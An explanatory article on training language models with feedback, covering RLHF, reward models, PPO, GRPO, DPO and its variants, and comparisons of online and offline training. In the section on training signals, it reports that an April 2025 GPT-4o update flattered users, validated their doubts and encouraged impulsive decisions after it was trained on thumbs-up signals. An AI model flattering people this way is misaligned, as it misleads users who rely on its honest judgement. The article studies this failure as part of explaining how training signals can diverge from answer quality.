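# Aligning language models with feedback: the methods, the data they need and how their gains are measured

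## What feedback-based alignment is

Feedback-based alignment is a family of methods that train a language model on judgements of answers. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads an answer and records whether it is good, whether it is better than a second answer, or what is wrong with it. Training then makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. The word "alignment" has a fairly modest sense here. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that produces what its user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception.

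### Why example answers are not enough

A language model first learns to continue text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of writing (more than 15 trillion tokens, or word pieces, for Meta's Llama 3) so that each next token becomes more probable given the ones before it. The resulting model can complete a recipe or a legal brief, but nothing in its training favours answering a question over following it with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

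Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. People write answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of those answers. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the written examples. The rule π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, is called the policy, and every method in this field changes it.

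Most prompts have many acceptable answers, but an example shows only one. Zeng and colleagues use the case of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. Their example answer apologises, gives a reason and promises a new date. It doesn't show whether a shorter reply would be even better, whether the apology matters more than the date, or how much worse it would be to invent an illness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in general: the loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it trains the model to imitate every example, including the careless ones.

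Their experiment gave the complaint some support. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked raters to compare the results with summaries the posts' authors had written. Raters preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. The advantage of feedback came partly from the feedback-trained models' longer summaries; length explained about a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters.

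Judging a response is also easier than writing one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this as a core reason why preference data works at all, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as people. It matters most when there is no right answer to copy. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the book, gives the examples of judging which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder.

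### The forms feedback takes

Suppose the model has offered the student two replies, a polite one and one that advises "Just say you were busy". A judge could respond in any of these ways:

- a comparison: the polite reply is better;
- a rating: the polite reply gets 6 out of 7, the other one 2;
- a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply;
- a written critique: the second reply is rude and offers no new deadline;
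- a correction: the judge rewrites the second reply and puts the deadline in.

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback. They are quick to make but convey little information. A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a robotics paper, points out. It carries less when the choice is predictable.

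Raters give somewhat more information when they compare more answers at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four answers, which gives up to two bits and means they read the prompt only once for all four. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders. The pairs are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, their reward model (the model that learns to score answers) overfitted in a single pass. To avoid this, they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

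Comparisons also don't record how much better the preferred answer is. If one policy's answers are slightly better than another's on nine prompts out of ten and disastrous on the tenth, it still wins nine of the ten comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that comparisons tend to produce policies with high median performance rather than high average performance. In some interfaces, raters also give the strength of their preference, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this to a binary choice before training.

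Ratings record how strong a preference is, but they are hard to keep consistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two side by side. The two methods ranked the answers differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. If that is right, the recorded preference depends partly on how the question is asked, and a model may learn different things from ratings than from comparisons.

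A critique can state what to change, but written critiques vary widely in how much information they give. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which uses mathematics problems, the simplest critique states only that the solution is incorrect, which is one bit of information. Another kind adds the correct answer. The most detailed kind goes through the solution step by step and justifies its verdict, so it can show where the reasoning failed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that written feedback takes labellers about three times as long as a comparison. The extra time would be worthwhile if the feedback gave much more than three times the information and training could use it.

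*Open Problems* describes fitting a reward model to free-form language as a hard inference problem, made worse by imprecise wording and cultural differences in how people phrase things. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress the feedback. The least compressed methods train the model on the full critique and the revised answer. Intermediate methods turn judges' views of each reasoning step into numbers, and the most compressed methods reduce a whole comparison to a single number. Compression loses the reasons behind the feedback but makes feedback much easier to collect in bulk. Tayal and colleagues think this increasingly justifies the loss now that language models can do the judging.

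### Who gives it

Paid raters supplied most of the early data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers on the summarisation project did. Lambert puts even a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Teams that want raters for advanced mathematics or coding have to book them weeks ahead.

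Users give feedback for free, mostly as thumbs up or down, and they know what they wanted from their prompts. Hired raters lack that knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the writer had wanted. Domain experts can catch errors that neither users nor hired raters would notice, but they cost more. Other language models are the cheapest judges by far, and an LLM judge (a model asked to grade answers or choose between them) can label more pairs in an afternoon than a team of contractors can in a month. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists known biases of such judges, including biases toward long answers and answers from their own model family. Researchers also often use simulated raters, where a program or a model replaces people in an experiment and applies a known scoring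 rule. This allows any number of labels and an exact check on whether the policy improved by that rule, but it assumes that people judge in roughly the same way.

The source of feedback affects its content as well as its cost. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) collected critiques of websites that two models had built. Code reviews identified about 15 issues per site, compared with two to four each from people's written comments, critiques inferred from how people used the site, and critiques from an AI agent that operated it. Written comments focused on filters, sorting and the shopping cart, while critiques inferred from use focused on search and its results. The inferred critiques were few but led to more added code than the written comments did, so the number of critiques is a poor measure of how much feedback a team has.

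### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons, most methods first assume something about where they come from. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula is exact only if the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

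Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

The formula gives a rough sense of how noisy human judgement is. If two raters choose independently, and each picks the higher-scoring answer with probability 84%, they agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did. An 84% chance corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, though the difference varies across real pairs, from near ties to obvious cases.

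A more serious simplification is that the model gives each answer one score for everybody and treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 73% of choices favour a blunt answer over a gentle one. The judges may all waver, or 73% of them may always want bluntness while the other 27% always want the opposite. Bradley-Terry assigns the same score difference of 1 in both cases, and a policy trained to maximise the score will tend towards bluntness for everyone.

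### The objective most methods share

Given scores, one could simply train the policy to produce the highest-scoring answers. In practice developers hold it back, by comparing it throughout training with a reference model: a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before feedback training, usually after SFT. The measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

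To compute the divergence, we divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the policy gives. For example, if a prompt has two possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time, the divergence is 0 when the policy does the same and 0.37 when the policy gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%. The divergence grows fastest when the policy starts giving answers that the reference model would almost never give.

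The shared objective is then to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from a collection of prompts, y is an answer drawn from the policy, and r(x, y) is the score of that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers, and the divergence is also averaged over prompts. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref.

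Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. InstructGPT added a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text, because without it feedback training made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

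This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely answers, suppose the scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, exactly as often as judges would choose it. With β = 10, it gives that answer only 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, even though judges would choose the other answer in more than a quarter of cases. So β determines how far the model turns a modest majority among judges into near certainty. For real prompts, the rescaling is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible answer, and methods differ in how they get around this. Some methods for written feedback don't use this objective and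 instead return to SFT, training on revised answers.

### Training signal, selection score and quality

Song writes the r in the objective as r*, an oracle that reflects what people actually prefer. Teams have only a score fitted to a limited number of judgements, and most disputes about feedback involve the difference between the two.

It helps to distinguish three quantities. The training signal is the feedback, or the score fitted to it, that training is meant to increase. The selection score is the number a team uses to choose which version of a model to keep or release. The quality that people care about is whether the answers are true, useful and good for the person who asked. The same number can serve as both training signal and selection score, but neither is the same as quality.

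Training on feedback can make a model worse in ways that the developer's tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Offline tests were generally good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results and began to withdraw it within days.

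The InstructGPT project had already faced a milder form of the same distinction. Its raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that these were what they really cared about. The project also shows that a stand-in score can be useful for choosing a model, even though it can miss what matters. By the usual test, which measures how well the model predicts unseen example answers, SFT should have stopped after one pass through the data. The team instead kept training and chose a version by its reward-model score, and human raters preferred the result. Asking annotators a narrower question can sometimes get closer to quality. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has them decide only whether a revised answer resolved the user's complaint, which an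 answer can do even if it loses a general comparison on style.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about how to use feedback, and their approaches fall into four groups. Some fit a reward model and train the policy online, using the reward model to score the policy's new answers so that the feedback stays relevant as the policy changes. Others train the policy directly on preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), because they think a separate reward model adds work for little benefit. Advocates of written feedback argue that recording only which answer someone prefers discards the most useful part of their judgement, so they train on critiques and corrections. A fourth group tries to use few or no human preferences and relies instead on written principles, other models or automatic checks.

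Papers on feedback-based alignment disagree about whether the choice of training method matters much once the data are the same, how much feedback a model needs, and whether carefully choosing what to label can reduce that amount. They also disagree about whether a higher preference score means a better model, which depends on how the gains are measured.

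## The case for a reward model and online training

People who favour a separate reward model believe that recognising a good answer is easier to learn than writing one, so they first use the human feedback to train the reward model. It can then score as many new answers as the policy produces. This lets training use the policy's current answers, including its latest mistakes, which may be unlike anything in an old set of comparisons.

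### The pipeline, from example answers to reinforcement learning

OpenAI began training InstructGPT, the classic case, with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Most of the project's prompts came from people using earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Labellers had to write the prompts for the first version themselves, because few users gave instructions to plain GPT-3.

The team then turned labellers' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts into preference pairs. Most of the answers came from SFT models.

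To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model and removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They trained the model to output a single number instead. For each pair, training minimises

−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ), where d = r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula used as a loss. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, but 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, and the parameters then change more. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and training the larger reward model could be unstable. The reward models matched labellers' choices 72% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other. They matched the choices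 of labellers whose judgements the team had left out of training 70% of the time.

The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy. A KL penalty on each token kept the policy close to the SFT model. Much of the approach's appeal is that once the reward model exists, generating and scoring another answer takes only computing time.

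Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. These results combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the full-size SFT model about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what training on comparison data added. We still can't tell whether the reward model was necessary, because the project didn't train a policy directly on the same data.

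### How PPO and GRPO update the policy

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many later projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both draw answers from the policy and change its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable:

change in parameters ∝ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. If every answer to a prompt scores between 5 and 7, then without the baseline b(x) the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, even the worst. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average. The ideal baseline is the policy's expected score on that prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the baseline.

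PPO estimates the baseline with another network, the value function, which predicts an answer's final score from the part written so far. In InstructGPT, this network started as a copy of the reward model. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set amount since the policy wrote the answer, typically about 20%, further change in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

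GRPO doesn't use a value function. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.71, to get +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four answers had the same score, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

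### A lead without new information

By 2024 there was good evidence that online training helped. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using the same loss function, a relative of DPO. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online policies, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to judge the policies' new answers. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, although the difference was small on two.

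The DeepMind team then tested possible explanations for online training's lead. They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Neither training offline on answers from a much stronger policy nor using larger policies closed the gap. Tang and colleagues concluded that drawing answers from the current policy was itself important. Their policies were small, mostly with 770 million parameters, and the raters were simulated.

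*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in policies trained on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO training went on, the policy kept getting better at predicting which of two unseen answers people had preferred, but its win rate peaked and then fell. With a reward model and GRPO, score and win rate rose together for the whole run. DPO did better while the policies were still close to the reference model. He and colleagues see a trade-off between DPO, which learns from real human labels on old answers, and RLHF, which learns from estimated labels on fresh ones.

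Those estimated labels make the lead puzzling. All the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original pairs, and no person judges the new answers it labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data can lose information about its source but can never add any. Using a reward model should therefore, at best, work as well as training directly on the original pairs.

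They also proved a stronger result. Any policy implies a score for each answer, based on how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model, and DPO fits these scores to the preference pairs. Both routes end at the same policy if the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring rules as the policy, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds it.

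In experiments, however, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. To make the two methods as alike as possible, they used the same SFT model, preference pairs and DPO settings for both. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. A round of online DPO even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human feedback.

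This was a mild form of online training because the team sampled all the summaries in one batch before the update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a range of methods, from training on a fixed dataset, to collecting new pairs every round, to fully online training.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that for many tasks, the rule for checking an answer is simpler than the rule for producing one. In one of their examples, a maze, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall. But a policy that finds a route from anywhere in the maze must specify which way to turn in every cell.

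If the rule for judging is simple, a neural network may learn it from fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that does well by that rule, so the search is in effect limited to policies optimal for some simple reward model. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so the same number of pairs leaves more policies consistent with the data. On this view, the fresh answers are a practical way to turn a simple rule for judging into a complicated rule for writing, and they don't supply information.

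There is some direct evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size. Swamy and colleagues also considered other explanations for the lead:

- Fresh answers might be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. Here the reply is an argument, not an experiment. Given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without drawing a single answer from it.
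- Offline training might do a worse job of keeping the policy close to the reference model. But both methods used the same penalty, and in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not fully closed the gap.
- Extra answers might make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information. The team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely moved.
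- Reward models might make better use of varied data. The team repeated the experiment with a narrow dataset of answers from the SFT policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the finished DPO policy.
- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needed explaining.

The narrow-dataset experiment is less conclusive than the others. When online training started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of answers. But the result also fits the explanation that offline training usually suffers because its pairs come from other models, so some of online training's usual lead may be due to fresh answers after all.

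The best support for the theory comes from two tasks where it predicts that online training should lose its lead. A two-word summary is hardly more complicated to write than to judge, and online training gained only about one point of win rate on that task. The other task used ROUGE-L as its score, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. Online training gave no improvement there, where judging requires knowing the reference summary and anyone who knows it can copy it.

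### What happens with less data

Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, and online DPO stayed roughly 10 to 12 win-rate points ahead of offline DPO throughout. So at least for these summaries, a separate reward model helped even with fewer labels, though a fraction of 93,000 pairs can still be a lot of data. The result is weaker support for their explanation, which predicts that the lead vanishes with unlimited data but not how it changes before that.

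A theoretical result gives one reason why a reward model might need fewer labels than DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which an answer has d measurable features but its quality depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, the error in DPO's implied scores is at least proportional to d/n. A reward model that is limited in how many features it can use can reduce the error to about k·log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n for DPO and 69/n for the reward model, so DPO would need around 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. Real language models are much more complicated than this, and standard reward-model training doesn't limit the number of features.

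The lead may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to check computer code and found that online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by less than 7 at 14 billion. Checking code is a different task from writing summaries, but the result is a reason not to assume that the lead of 10 to 12 points holds for much larger policies.

Swamy and colleagues thought that a policy's implied scores were less accurate because the policy had to learn the harder job of generating answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges this explanation more directly, with a test on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, a policy's implied scores picked out the correct route in 99.3% of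 unseen pairs, slightly better than a separate reward model's 98.0%, even though the policy couldn't generate a single correct route.

They attribute the usual difference to wording. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the implied score of one answer may lower that of a paraphrase. In a simple test, models learned to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the researchers reworded the answers, separate reward models were still right every time, while the policies' implied scores were right only about 2% of the time. On new subjects, such as code after training on general chat, the implied scores did as well as the reward models or better. Both teams found that a separate reward model is often more accurate close to its training data, but the reason is still in dispute.

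### How much rests on the reward model

The whole approach depends on the reward model being good. Once the human labels are in, every score comes from the reward model, and training moves the policy towards whatever it scores highly. Tang and colleagues saw their preference models become less accurate during training, as the policy's answers drifted away from the original pairs. According to Shi and colleagues' theory, DPO has the advantage, even with unlimited data, when the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent people's preferences, while RLHF has the advantage when the reward model is adequate but the policy is too limited.

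Developers can limit the damage with the KL penalty, or by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and refitting the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of the latter. The most accurate reward model available may not be the best choice, because accuracy measures only whether the model puts answers in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that the distance between the scores matters too.

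Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time. One reward model gives them nearly equal scores, and another spreads its scores out:

| Answer | True quality | Flat scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.0 |

The flat scores rank the answers correctly, while the spread-out scores wrongly put B above A. Both sets average 0.5. With that average as the baseline, the flat scores give advantages of +0.01, 0 and −0.01, and the spread-out scores give +0.1, +0.4 and −0.5. If training can adjust each answer's probability separately, true quality at first rises 42 times as fast with the spread-out scores, because they lower the probability of the useless answer C much faster.

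The KL penalty can make the difference permanent. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the flat scores still gives answer C 30% of the time, and average true quality rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. Under the spread-out scores, average quality reaches 0.81.

Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores across the answers the policy is likely to give. They proved that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying the flat scores by 40 would solve the problem in the table, so for their experiments they first put all the reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance after that if most of its range separates answers that the policy rarely gives. GRPO also rescales the scores, dividing them by their standard deviation for each prompt. In the table, this would put the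 flat scores slightly ahead at first. The researchers nonetheless report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, a simpler method that compares each answer with the average of the others. Scores from a strong public reward model stood in for true quality. One of the reward models tested ranked answers exactly as that model did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an ordinary reward model could even improve true quality more than training with the true scores.

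After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. There were only six reward models, and one whose scores had been deliberately compressed strongly influenced the second figure. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality. In best-of-N, where only the order of the scores counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

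*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar case with a language model as the judge. After 250 training steps, the judge was right on 79.2% of test pairs. A later version was more accurate but produced a weaker policy when used for online training.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the best one differed from policy to policy. A high benchmark ranking is therefore not enough to choose a reward model. A team can judge one better by sampling a few answers per prompt from its own policy and checking both the order of the scores and how far apart they are.

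## The case for training directly on preference pairs

A reward model has to rank answers accurately, spread its scores out and suit the policy it will train. People who train directly on preference pairs think a team can skip the reward model and train the policy on a fixed set of pairs with a simple loss. They think this takes less compute than reinforcement learning, is more stable and usually works well enough.

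PPO can need four networks at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), and it has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and generates nothing during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. With almost no hyperparameter tuning, DPO did about as well as PPO or better on the paper's three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler code and more stable training as DPO's main attractions.

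### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the exact solution to the shared objective. In symbols, the best policy for a scoring rule r is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. To see why this policy is best, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy we choose. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy.

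The next step is to read the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given score, we ask which score would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the difference between their scores, which is all the Bradley-Terry model needs. Write y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, and put the policy in training, π, in place of π*. The difference in scores is then the margin

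m = β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

The Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. Reward models are trained with the same loss, but DPO uses it to adjust the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution still allows any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could express. Subtracting the right constant for each prompt puts any reward function into the DPO form without changing the predicted choices or the best policy.

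### One pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), from 0 to 2 for the chosen answer and lowered it from 0 to −3 for the rejected one. The policy is now 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one.

The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The policy therefore implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62, that a judge prefers the chosen answer. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

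The update for each pair raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is β times a weight, which equals one minus the probability that the policy implies for the recorded choice:

| Margin | Implied probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
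| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly and gives little weight to those it already ranks correctly with confidence. In the original experiments, removing this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

When β is 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the difference between the log-ratios to reach 20, so the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about 485 million. Long answers can reach this factor with only small changes to each token's probability, because the changes multiply across hundreds of tokens.

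### What three variants change

The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If the data contain one label per pair, as they usually do, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin minimizes it, which weakens the KL penalty.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) deals with this by giving the policy a target. In the form set out by Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, its loss is

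( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1 the target is 5. That happens to be the difference in the worked pair, so the IPO loss there is already zero and would rise if training pushed the answers further apart. The loss comes from replacing the Bradley-Terry score with the chance that an answer beats one drawn from the reference model. Such a chance can't exceed 1, so even unanimous judges can't make the score infinite.

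Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers marked good or bad, so it can use a thumbs-down on a single reply, which DPO can't because it needs a second reply for comparison. KTO compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. It trains the policy to raise the log-ratios of good answers above the baseline and lower those of bad answers below it. Kahneman and Tversky's psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the shape of the loss. A team can also give good and bad answers different weights, which helps if users give one rating much more often than the other.

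Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model, which saves memory. It scores each answer by β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss trains the policy to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Without averaging, long answers would tend to score low because they have more tokens. An answer of 200 tokens with a total log-probability of −120 is less probable than one of 100 tokens with −80, but its average per token is higher, at −0.6 against −0.8. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so the team has to rely on a low learning rate and a short run. Length-normalised DPO is a compromise that keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length.

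Changing the shape of the loss doesn't fix everything. Hu and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a DPO-type loss that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones. At the start of training the log-ratios are all 0, and both DPO and IPO can lower their loss by moving them away from 0, even on prompts where the policy should not change. This is a weak argument for a separate reward model, though, because DPO and RLHF have the same best policy with ideal data, so RLHF with a uniform KL penalty has the same problem.

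### Does the difference matter more than the level?

Someone still has to choose the two answers in each pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that the difference in quality between the answers matters more than how good either one is. If so, a pair need not include the best answer available. A model could improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even when it can already write better answers than both.

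The first test counted bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers that each had three headings left it close to the original 5.9.

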